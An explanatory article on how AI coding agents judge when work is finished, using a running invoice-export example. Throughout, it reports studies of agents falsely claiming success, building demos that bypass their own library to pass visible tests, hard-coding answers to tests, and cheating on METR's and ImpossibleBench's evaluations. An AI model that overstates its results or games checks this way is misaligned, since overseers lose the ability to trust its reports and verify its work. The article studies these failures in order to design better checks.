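Skills drawn from successful work do better. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a method that compiles them from runs that passed verification. With such skills, GPT-6 Luna at low effort passed 72.8% of scenarios on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, up from 50.3% without them. So recent models can still gain from being told how to do something. But on another benchmark, Luna gained more from running at maximum effort than from the skills.

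### Which rules carry over to other tasks

One argument for outcome criteria is that they transfer better because they name no tools or steps, so nothing in them becomes outdated when those change. The harm from misplaced templates fits this argument. The use of uv does too, because agents that follow named tools so readily will probably follow outdated instructions just as readily.

But outcome criteria can depend on their setting too. "`npm test` exits 0" doesn't apply to a project without JavaScript, and the column order in the invoice export suits one accountant. Anthropic's audit rule is a process rule, yet it works equally well for a bug fix or a market report. It is more useful to ask whether a rule relies on a fact that may be false elsewhere than whether it concerns the result or the process.

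A rule that applies to almost any task may still not improve the results. The test-first rule suits almost any program, yet neither Alonso and colleagues nor the article on Fowler's site reported that it improved results. The addition that seemed to prevent damage was the map of related tests, which is useless outside its own project. The instruction to look up and run the tests related to a change could carry over, provided that somebody builds a new map for each project.

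None of these experiments compared outcome criteria with process rules on the same new task. SkillsBench comes closest to testing whether process guidance transfers, because contributors had to write or find the skills independently of the benchmark's tasks. Its gains are therefore good evidence against the strong claim that process guidance works only on the tasks it was written for.

Rules about evidence seem the most likely to survive a change of task. Besides Anthropic's claim, a result in *Skill∞* (2026) suggests this. Its agents revise both their own skills and the procedure for revising them. One revision to the procedure added a stricter rule that a fix counts only if a new run makes progress on the failure it was meant to correct, so mentioning the failure in the skill is not enough. Pass rates rose by 24 points in mathematics, 22 in media work and 11 in software engineering, and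 *Skill∞* attributes these gains to the stricter rule. However, the experiment compared the whole revised procedure with the original, so it can't isolate that rule's effect. The overall gain was under five points, so other fields gained much less or declined.

Limits on scope and side effects should also carry over when they describe a kind of action. "Make no change that the request doesn't need" applies to a spreadsheet as well as to code, but "don't push to the main branch" doesn't limit what an agent does with email. Rules against exploiting tests should carry over too, if agents follow them. Prescribed sequences of steps depend on the model as well as the task.

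Named commands, libraries, file paths and running times are specific to the project they were written for. Removing them would be a mistake, because agents almost never used the Python package manager uv unless a file mentioned it. The manager could put "run the tests that cover your change, and report any you could not run" in the definition of done for every task, and keep the command that runs those tests in the project's instruction file.

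## Deciding who declares the work finished

The agent can stop before meeting the criteria for the invoice export, even if the manager wrote them well, because something has to decide when the run ends. This completion judge can be the working agent, a second model, a script or a person. These judges differ mainly in the evidence they can use.

| Completion judge | Evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
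| The working agent | Everything it has read and done, plus any command it chooses to run | Accepts its own unverified claims |
| A second model | Whatever the harness passes on, often just the conversation | Accepts a confident account of unfinished work |
| A script | The files and the running program | Passes anything its tests don't cover |
| A person | The result itself, and knowledge of what they wanted | Runs short of time and relies on the agent's report |

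### How Claude Code and Codex decide

Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a second model. Suppose the manager types `/goal` followed by "the export tests pass and last quarter's totals match the sales report". According to Anthropic, the run then goes as follows:

1. Claude Code starts the agent immediately, with the condition as its instruction.
2. The agent works until it would normally hand control back to the user. The guide to `/goal` calls this whole stretch a turn.
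3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku.
4. The small model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance for the agent. "Met" ends the goal as achieved, and "impossible" ends it as failed.

Claude Code delays the decision on whether the work is finished while commands or helper agents are running in the background. If the agent responds to the small model for several consecutive turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, returns control to the user and leaves the goal set.

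The small model can't run commands or open files, so its evidence can be out of date. Suppose the agent runs the tests, they pass, and it then edits the export again. The conversation still contains the passing result. The small model might detect that the edit came later, but it can't check whether the edit broke anything.

Claude Code lets users attach a "Stop hook", a script or prompt that runs whenever a turn ends and decides whether the agent may stop. The `/goal` command is a shortcut for a hook with a prompt. A script that runs the export tests after the final edit doesn't rely on the agent's account of the results. A goal lasts for one session, but a hook in a settings file applies to every session the file covers, so it suits a standing definition of done such as "all tests pass". Somebody has to write the script, though, and it can only check conditions that a program can test.

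Codex has a command of the same name, but there the agent doing the work also decides when it is finished. According to OpenAI's documentation, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. In OpenAI's longer guide, the model can mark a goal complete, while the user or the system controls pausing, resuming and clearing it. Before marking it complete, the model should compare the objective with evidence such as changed files and test results. This check is an instruction to the model that did the work, since OpenAI implemented the feature mainly through prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs.

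Codex has one advantage over Anthropic's small model because it can open the exported file and rerun the tests before it answers. Neither company's guide gives an error rate for its judge, so we can't tell from the guides which arrangement stops too early more often.

*openJiuwen* (2026) describes a coding-agent framework that offers both arrangements and a combination of the two. Its judge returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and the harness separately enforces limits on attempts, time and resources. OpenAI likewise distinguishes an exhausted budget from a completed goal. This separation avoids the problem with writing a turn limit into the goal condition.

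### Asking the same judge repeatedly

A judge that runs after every turn has many chances to end the run by mistake. Suppose it wrongly answers "met" 2% of the time when the work is unfinished. If its errors are independent, the probability that it stops the run too early at some point in 20 unfinished turns is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

A judge that correctly identifies unfinished work 98% of the time would therefore end a third of such runs too soon. Keeping this below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% or lower per verdict. A wrong "met" ends the run, so it does more harm than a wrong "not yet met", after which the agent gets another turn and the judge can correct its verdict.

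The errors probably aren't independent, because the judge rereads much of the same conversation each time. Suppose it wrongly declares the work finished in 20% of checks on one task in ten and never on the others, which still averages 2%. Over 20 checks, it would end about 99% of runs on the difficult tasks too early, but only about 10% of runs overall. If the judge always gave the same verdict on a task, asking it 20 times would be no riskier than asking once.

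The error rate can also rise during a run, in which case 33% would be too low. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) calls a judge "in-band" if it sees only what the agent has put in the conversation, and notes that such a judge can't see evidence that exists only in outside systems. If the agent wrongly believes that it has published the export, it will probably repeat this as fact in later messages, so the judge will read the claim more often as the run goes on. The reasons the judge gives might make this worse. If the reason is "no evidence that the totals match", the agent may compare the totals, or it may simply write that they match.

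Judges can also tell an agent to continue when the work is already finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested several ways to make coding agents stop sooner when fixing software issues. Telling the agent to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed lowered the cost by only 8.4%. Asking the agent, when its own test first passed, whether it would submit changed the cost by less than 1%. A fresh copy of the same model also acted as a judge, given the issue, the patch and the output of the passing test. It said to continue on 160 of 272 patches that already passed hidden tests.

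Some of this caution was reasonable, since the judge couldn't see the hidden tests. But a simple rule that counted passing tests reduced cost more. In one harness, the rule cut cost by 54.2% and lowered the success rate by 2.8 points, while the fresh judge cut cost by 32.5% and lowered the success rate by 2.3 points. This is good evidence for using a script when a task already has relevant tests, but it doesn't apply to tasks without them.

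Agents often seem to stop late in this kind of work. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that, in solved runs by five models on three benchmarks, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct patch. Some of the later edits broke the fix, so continuing to work isn't always the safer choice. The figures don't cover how often agents stop too early, because a run that ended before a correct patch wasn't counted as solved.

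### Agents that claim success and fail

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false claims of success in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecoms company. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's systems with the required state.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success and no admission of failure. Advani identified these false successes by searching the closing messages for set phrases, and human labels agreed with 91.5% of the results in a sample of 200. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. They made up about 6% of all runs, and roughly one in ten airline and shop runs.

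The telecoms customer could check the state of the system independently, which may explain the low figure there. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three settings worked this way. The figure also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

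Advani found a higher share on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. But this is not a general rate for coding agents, because the study used old models such as GPT-4o and included only runs in which the agent had recorded a status.

Advani then asked five models to pick out the false successes on τ²-bench from transcripts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging transcripts without the agent's closing message.

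Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, and Advani concludes from this that judges have the information but fail to use it. It is probably fairer to compare that score with Sonnet's 0.576 on full transcripts without the specification, which suggests that the specification helped slightly. With only about 200 runs, the difference could also be chance. Either way, the judges were far from reliable even when they knew exactly what the customer required.

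Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Three of them rated transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" as much more complete than transcripts that admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people could review only 10% of runs, those chosen by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But about half of the classifier's alarms would be false. When Advani trained such classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on shop tasks, or the reverse, the best scored only 0.70. The classifiers had presumably learned how agents phrase false claims in one business, so they would be unreliable for judging completion in others.

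The models that Advani used as judges are no longer current, and they had to decide whether an agent had dealt with a customer's whole request. That is much harder to tell from a conversation than whether "`npm test` exits 0", so the results are more worrying for a goal such as "the customer's problem is solved", where a polite closing message looks like evidence.

Not all newer models lean towards claiming success. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents to report which stage a task had reached. On telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra named the right stage in every report while work was under way, once the researchers disregarded a formatting problem. After the work was finished, it was right in only 48.1% of reports, and every wrong answer named an earlier stage.

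But circumstances can greatly affect how often agents falsely claim completion. In scripted tasks with nine deployed models, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The researchers made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The agents may have considered their own part of the work done. A definition of done should therefore state whether it includes steps that someone else has to take, such as another team publishing the invoice export.

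### Reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks have fixed tasks and no real user. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. An LLM found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded. That is about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, though one session can contain several.

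The method misses false completions that developers never noticed or quietly repaired, so the true number is probably higher. Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes over time, but it didn't necessarily become more common, because the rate of episodes per user message fell. Part of the growth may also come from a change in the sample. Command-line sessions had a larger share of misreporting than sessions in a code editor, and they were concentrated in the later months. Within each group, the trend was not statistically significant.

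Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures may understate how often agents correct themselves, because Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which a developer had objected or corrected the agent. They would have missed an agent that noticed its own false claim and withdrew it before the developer replied.

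Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took their first set of cases from those that Tang's team had labelled as misreporting, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. They selected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the task's success. That percentage applies only to these admitted problems, not to agents' reports in general.

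To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Even this percentage isn't a rate of false completion, because a report of completed work can contain such a claim. In one of the admitted cases, the agent created four to-do files as intended but reported the wrong total.

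An agent can have real evidence and still be wrong that the work is finished. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted to update still showed conflicts. A script that ran only the tests would have missed the mistake too. Requiring that the pull request show no conflicts, with its current status as proof, would have exposed it.

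Yang and colleagues also built a detector with GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the session's record of commands and results, guided by the kinds of false claim found in the first part of the study. The detector found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When the researchers gave Astra the same record and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

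These results are much better than Advani's, which suggests that a strong model can be a useful judge if it has the full record and checks one claim at a time. But the tests differ, because Yang and colleagues compared claims with the record and left out any that the record couldn't settle, whereas Advani compared whole runs with the state of the company's systems. A small model that reads the conversation once at the end of each turn may also do worse than Astra with a detailed procedure.

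### Passing checks on unfinished work

A script avoids the problem of persuasive language, but it is only as reliable as its tests. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) studied 118 repair attempts by two small open models on 31 tasks. The sample can't show how often a passing check is misleading, but some cases show how it happens.

One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it out, and a "flush" sends it immediately. In Django, a wrapper around the output ignored explicit requests to flush. Qwen3-Coder made the wrapper flush after every write, but the wrapper still ignored explicit requests. The project's official test wrote some text, requested a flush, wrote more text, and checked whether any flush had happened. The test passed because the writes had caused one.

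Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes before making the explicit request, and the patch failed. The patch also caused an error with outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before the change. The other model, Devstral, passed the same official test with a correct repair, so the test result alone couldn't distinguish the two patches. The criterion was right, since an explicit request should reach the output, but the test also counted earlier flushes from a different operation.

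In another Django task, Devstral claimed a fix although neither requested test suite had run any tests. Its edit had put an undefined name into a function that the test program needed in order to start. A script that only counted failing tests could approve this result, because the count would be zero. A script used as the judge should confirm that the intended tests ran and passed, and treat "could not run" as "not yet met".

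### What a separate judge can fix

An agent may declare the invoice export finished without having compared its totals with the sales report. A separate judge can prevent this, either a script that compares the totals itself or a second model that rejects the claim until the agent shows the figures. A judge can also keep an agent working if the agent tends to stop after a first implementation, as Provencher observed with GPT-6 Astra. The judge needs better evidence than the agent's closing message, since a second model that reads only a confident summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

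But a judge that faithfully applies the manager's first definition would still accept the file with drafts and cancelled invoices. Replacing the working agent with a stronger model or a stricter script wouldn't help, because the file meets the condition as written. A second model might question the drafts if it knew the file was for a tax return, but it would go beyond the stated criteria and might also reject files the manager wanted.

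For the export, the manager could have a script run the tests and compare the totals, and have a second model check conditions that require reading, such as whether the agent reported every deviation from the plan. Once the work passes both checks, the accountant should open an exported file in the spreadsheet where it will be used. Consulting the accountant after every turn would be too slow, but only the accountant knows what the file has to do and can reject it for a reason that nobody wrote down.

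## Checking what was delivered when the visible tests pass

Until the accountant opens an exported file, the manager may know only that the agent has stopped and that every test passes. Those tests are visible checks if the agent could see their results while it worked. A held-out check is meant to test the same thing, but the agent never sees it, and somebody runs it after the agent stops. Comparing the two results gives an idea of how reliable a visible pass is.

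### Rebuilding a table component

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour in another framework, Angular. Both agents were versions of GitHub's command-line agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The task file asked for a reusable library that a developer could import into any Angular application, and said not to build the components as "monolithic demos".

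The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. The original table passed all of them, so a faithful copy could too. A library has no page of its own, so the tests had to run on a demo application that displayed the table. Agents could never read the tests' code. The instructions came in three versions:

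- **No access:** The agent had to verify its own work and stop when it believed the implementation was complete and correct.
- **Access with a warning:** The agent could run the tests and see which ones failed by name, but the instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Access with a looser prompt:** The warning was gone, and the instructions told the agent to fix whatever failed and run the tests again.

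Each agent made three runs under each version, 18 in total. The last column below covers four functions that Ma and colleagues audited: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

| Test access | Agent | Tests passed, out of 222 | Audited functions that the library lacked or the demo bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
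| With warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Looser prompt | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Looser prompt | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access, the agents built real libraries, but these lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which exercise pieces of code in isolation and missed much of what happens when somebody clicks or drags. Only one of the six agents considered a fuller test in a browser, but it decided that its unit tests covered the logic. Its library failed 33 tests.

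With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT's, the demo contained its own version of at least one function the library should have provided. The remaining GPT run looked at the test tool's help page once, never ran the tests and finished in about nine minutes. It delivered a real library that scored 161, much like the libraries from agents without access.

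### Finding out which code the tests exercise

For each of the four functions, Ma and colleagues checked whether the library had code that tracked the relevant state, such as which rows the user had selected, and whether the demo called that code. The 12 runs with access gave them 48 functions to audit. In 12 cases the library had the code but the demo never called it, and in eight the library had no such code.

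To confirm that uncalled code was dead, the researchers used ablation. They replaced the library's method with a version that does nothing, kept its name and inputs so that the program still compiled, and reran the tests for that function. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo was using its own copy of the resizing code. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change broke 12 of the 29 tests. Disabling the 12 dead functions broke no tests, while disabling each of three working functions for comparison broke at least one.

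A developer could do this for the invoice export in a few minutes by making the export function return an empty file in a throwaway copy of the application, then rerunning the tests. If every test still passes, the tests aren't checking the export code. In the Claude run, 17 resizing tests passed with resizing disabled, presumably because they checked things like whether the resize handle was visible. If a test fails, that shows only that the test depends on the code.

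The agents' closing messages gave little sign of the problem. One GPT agent said it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that all the tests passed, but its entire implementation was a single 1,758-line application file, with no library.

Access to the tests also coincided with less care over things they didn't measure. In all three runs without access, Claude included the file needed to publish the library as a package and 10 or 11 test files of its own. In all six runs with access, it included neither, even though four of those runs produced a library that the demo used for all four functions.

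### A stopping condition with two halves

The looser prompt told the agent to exit "when wild-test passes and you've covered what the task requires". The agent could check the first condition by running wild-test, the test tool, but had only its own judgment for the second. All six runs under this prompt passed at least 221 tests, but only one produced a library that provided all four functions to the demo. The other five fell short even though the task file spelled out the requirement for a reusable library.

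The second half needed its own check. For example, someone else could write a small application that imports the library and contains no sorting or selection code. Running the 222 tests on that application would test the library instead of the agent's demo. The runs without access had produced nothing that the tests could run on, so Ma and colleagues did something similar and built a demo by hand around each of the six libraries.

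This makes the comparison between access and no access less reliable than it looks. The hand-built demos called the libraries by design, so the audit couldn't have found a bypassed library in those runs. One of the Claude libraries had no arrow-key navigation of its own, yet the audit recorded no problem with keyboard movement. The scores also depended on the hand-built demos. One GPT score fell from 170 to 148 when the researchers removed navigation code they had wrongly supplied. The ablation doesn't have this weakness, and it shows directly that an agent can earn a near-perfect score while the product is unused or missing.

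It's harder to say how common this is, because the experiment covered one task and two agents, with models that their makers have since replaced. The looser prompt also changed several instructions at once. Claude left functions out of the library or unused only under that prompt, but with three runs per version, both bad runs would fall under it one time in five even if the prompt made no difference. The warning didn't stop GPT from bypassing three of the four functions in both of the runs where it used the tests. This is a different problem from deliberately exploiting a faulty check, and Ma and colleagues don't regard it as cheating, because a correct library would have passed every test.

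### Tests of single features and tests of combinations

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and held-out results on 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for the data format JSON, has a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, about 110,000. Each visible test covers a single feature, while the held-out tests mostly combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might ask for all three in one query, which the specification also requires. The measure is simple:

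gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

This resembles the criterion-intent gap, but it counts tests instead of runs. A program with a 20-point gap could be useless to its owner or fail only in rare situations.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so it was hard to tell from those tests which model had built the better program. The models differed clearly on the held-out tests, and the gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for models that did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Strong models had gaps too, and those for Claude Code running Opus 4.6 were roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the harness chose which version of the program to develop further.

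The gap was also larger on bigger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

In one database, the agent had written separate code for joining, grouping and filtering. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The most extreme case was a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, scoring 97% on them and 0% on the held-out tests. The harness had selected it over a real compiler from earlier in the same run, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. Zhao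 and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare.

They nevertheless call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too strong. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an agent that sincerely tried to build a complete database would probably also do worse on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Difficulty could also explain much of why the gap grows with task size. Each step of an agent's work was limited to ten minutes, or 20 for compilers, which probably hindered work on an operating-system kernel more than on a JSON parser. Whatever its cause, the gap measures how far the visible score overstates what the program can do.

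### Whether maintainers would accept the work

Held-out tests can't cover everything that matters to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied maintainers' decisions using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent's patch passes if it satisfies tests based on the original developer's fix. The agent doesn't see these tests, so it can't work towards them as the agents with the data table did.

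For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection didn't necessarily mean that a patch was bad. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the share of AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

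METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't detect. Others had functional faults that the tests missed: they broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't resolve the issue.

These results come from older models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after a review, which human developers normally get. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an earlier, smaller study on harder issues. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge.

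Telling agents what reviewers want doesn't seem to be enough. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave four models each project's review constraints along with the issue, then checked those constraints with a second set of tests. Of 644 patches that passed the tests of the fix itself, 221 (34.3%) failed the tests of the constraints. GPT-5.5 produced 227 patches that passed the first set and 160 that passed both. These failures came from automated tests, so they can't be due to a reviewer's mood on the day. The rate doesn't show how much stating the constraints helped.

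### Tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench Verified can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 problems, and behaviour that the description didn't mention in another 18.8%.

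One problem was to add variable types to the diagrams produced by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails before the tests check any diagram. In another problem, the original developer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

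A pass on a test like this can be misleading as well. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. An agent without that memory could write equally good code and still fail the tests.

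METR had assumed that the tests reject almost no valid patches, and in a side check of failed patches, it found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and METR didn't choose its failed patches at random. An overly strict test also does no harm unless an agent writes a correct solution that fails it. The 82 flawed problems OpenAI found are about 16% of the full set, but the overall rate is unknown because OpenAI didn't examine 362 of the problems. If the tests reject valid patches more often than METR's side check suggests, METR's 24-point difference is too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests.

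OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Human reviewers considered incomplete tests the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review by agents and a researcher gave 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because the initial screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, which overly lenient tests don't produce.

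### Whether more tests close the gap

Adding a test to results an agent has already delivered can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. It can therefore reduce wrongful acceptances but not increase them, and increase wrongful rejections but not reduce them. For example, a test for the name `get_annotation` adds wrongful rejections without catching any bad diagram. This reasoning doesn't apply to future results, because an agent that sees the new test will work differently.

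Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests the same. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no sign that something is missing. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. The gap can also shrink without the program improving, if the harder visible tests lower the visible score.

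*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a smaller but steadier benefit on programs that agents extend through a series of requests. When agents could see tests for behaviour that had to keep working, success rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Some of the gain came from agents breaking less of the earlier work, and some came from visible tests showing them names and conventions that later hidden tests also relied on. Part of the gain may therefore reflect less working code being wrongly rejected rather than better software.

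Test coverage can matter more than the number of tests. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler that passed an established test suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler then scored 83.3% on held-out tests by Zhao and colleagues. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have refused to compile, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. Another 900 programs like those in the established suite would hardly have helped, because that suite checks only that valid programs give correct output.

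Giving the agent more attempts doesn't help if no visible test fails. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed the held-out ones, depending on the method. With one model, all 55 programs passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so the agent revised none of them, but five failed the held-out tests.

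Agents can write some of the missing tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), models attempted 41 new programming problems, and 596 of their solutions compiled and passed the public sample tests. Tests written by a Claude agent caught more of the faulty solutions than tests generated in four other ways, at every number of test inputs tried. The study had no complete official set of tests, so it can't show how many faults the agent missed.

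But agents' tests of their own work seem much less useful. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to programs in stages. When an agent's final run of its own tests passed, the hidden tests for the new feature passed only 52.7% of the time, and 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. On stages where some agents' own tests passed and others' failed, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time for the first group and 47.9% for the second, so the agents' tests barely predicted the hidden results. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably build the same misunderstanding into its tests. A second agent that writes tests from the request, without seeing the code, has a better chance of catching the mistake. But its tests could still require a name that nobody specified, as in the Pylint case.

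In the table experiment, agents with access to the tests implemented almost all the required behaviour but often didn't deliver a usable library. One more visible test that imports the library would catch that fault, but the agent might then neglect something else that nobody tests, such as the files needed to publish the package. This is a reason to hold out some checks, preferably ones that use the product differently from the visible tests. Once somebody tells the agent how it failed a held-out check, that check is no longer held out, and judging the repaired version requires a fresh one. For the invoice export, the manager could let the agent compare last quarter's totals with the sales report while holding back an older quarter with many cancelled invoices. If the export fails on the older quarter and the agent repairs it, the manager will need a third quarter to test the repair.

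## Forbidding shortcuts, and how far the prohibition holds

The agents in *Building to the Test* bypassed their own library without tampering with any test. Agents can also pass other checks by taking shortcuts that the person who wrote the check would reject. Suppose a manager's definition of done requires the totals in an invoice export to match the quarterly sales report, and they don't. The agent could correct the export or alter the report, and the comparison would pass either way. To prevent the agent from altering the report, the manager might add "and do not game the check" to the definition.

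The extra line takes almost no effort to write. Its value depends on whether the agent obeys it and also applies it to shortcuts the manager never thought of.

### How shortcuts distort a measurement

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows.

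| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The estimate for the same model ranges from a long day's work to nearly seven working weeks, about a 24-fold difference, depending on what counts as done. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR also believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, but it didn't test this.

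### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did test it, by altering two existing sets of coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. The "one-off" version has a single test that expects a wrong answer, for example 3 where the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version has two tests that require different answers to the same question. A program that follows the instructions fails in both versions, so a pass almost always means the model took a shortcut. The tasks were 103 short programming problems and 349 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. The eight models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are no longer current.

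Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the short problems with conflicting tests. All four included the instruction "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The loosest also told the model to pass all tests, and another left out that demand. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of problems. The strictest prompt told the model to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain any it found, and not to shape its code to pass them. With this prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of problems and o3 on 33%.

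In these runs, the models could only submit code and had no tools for editing files. The order in capitals therefore forbade a shortcut they could hardly have taken, and it didn't stop them from taking others, such as writing code that behaves differently when it recognises a particular test. The strict prompt worked far better, but it both prohibited something and gave the model an alternative, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. None of the prompts significantly changed how many of the original, solvable problems the models solved.

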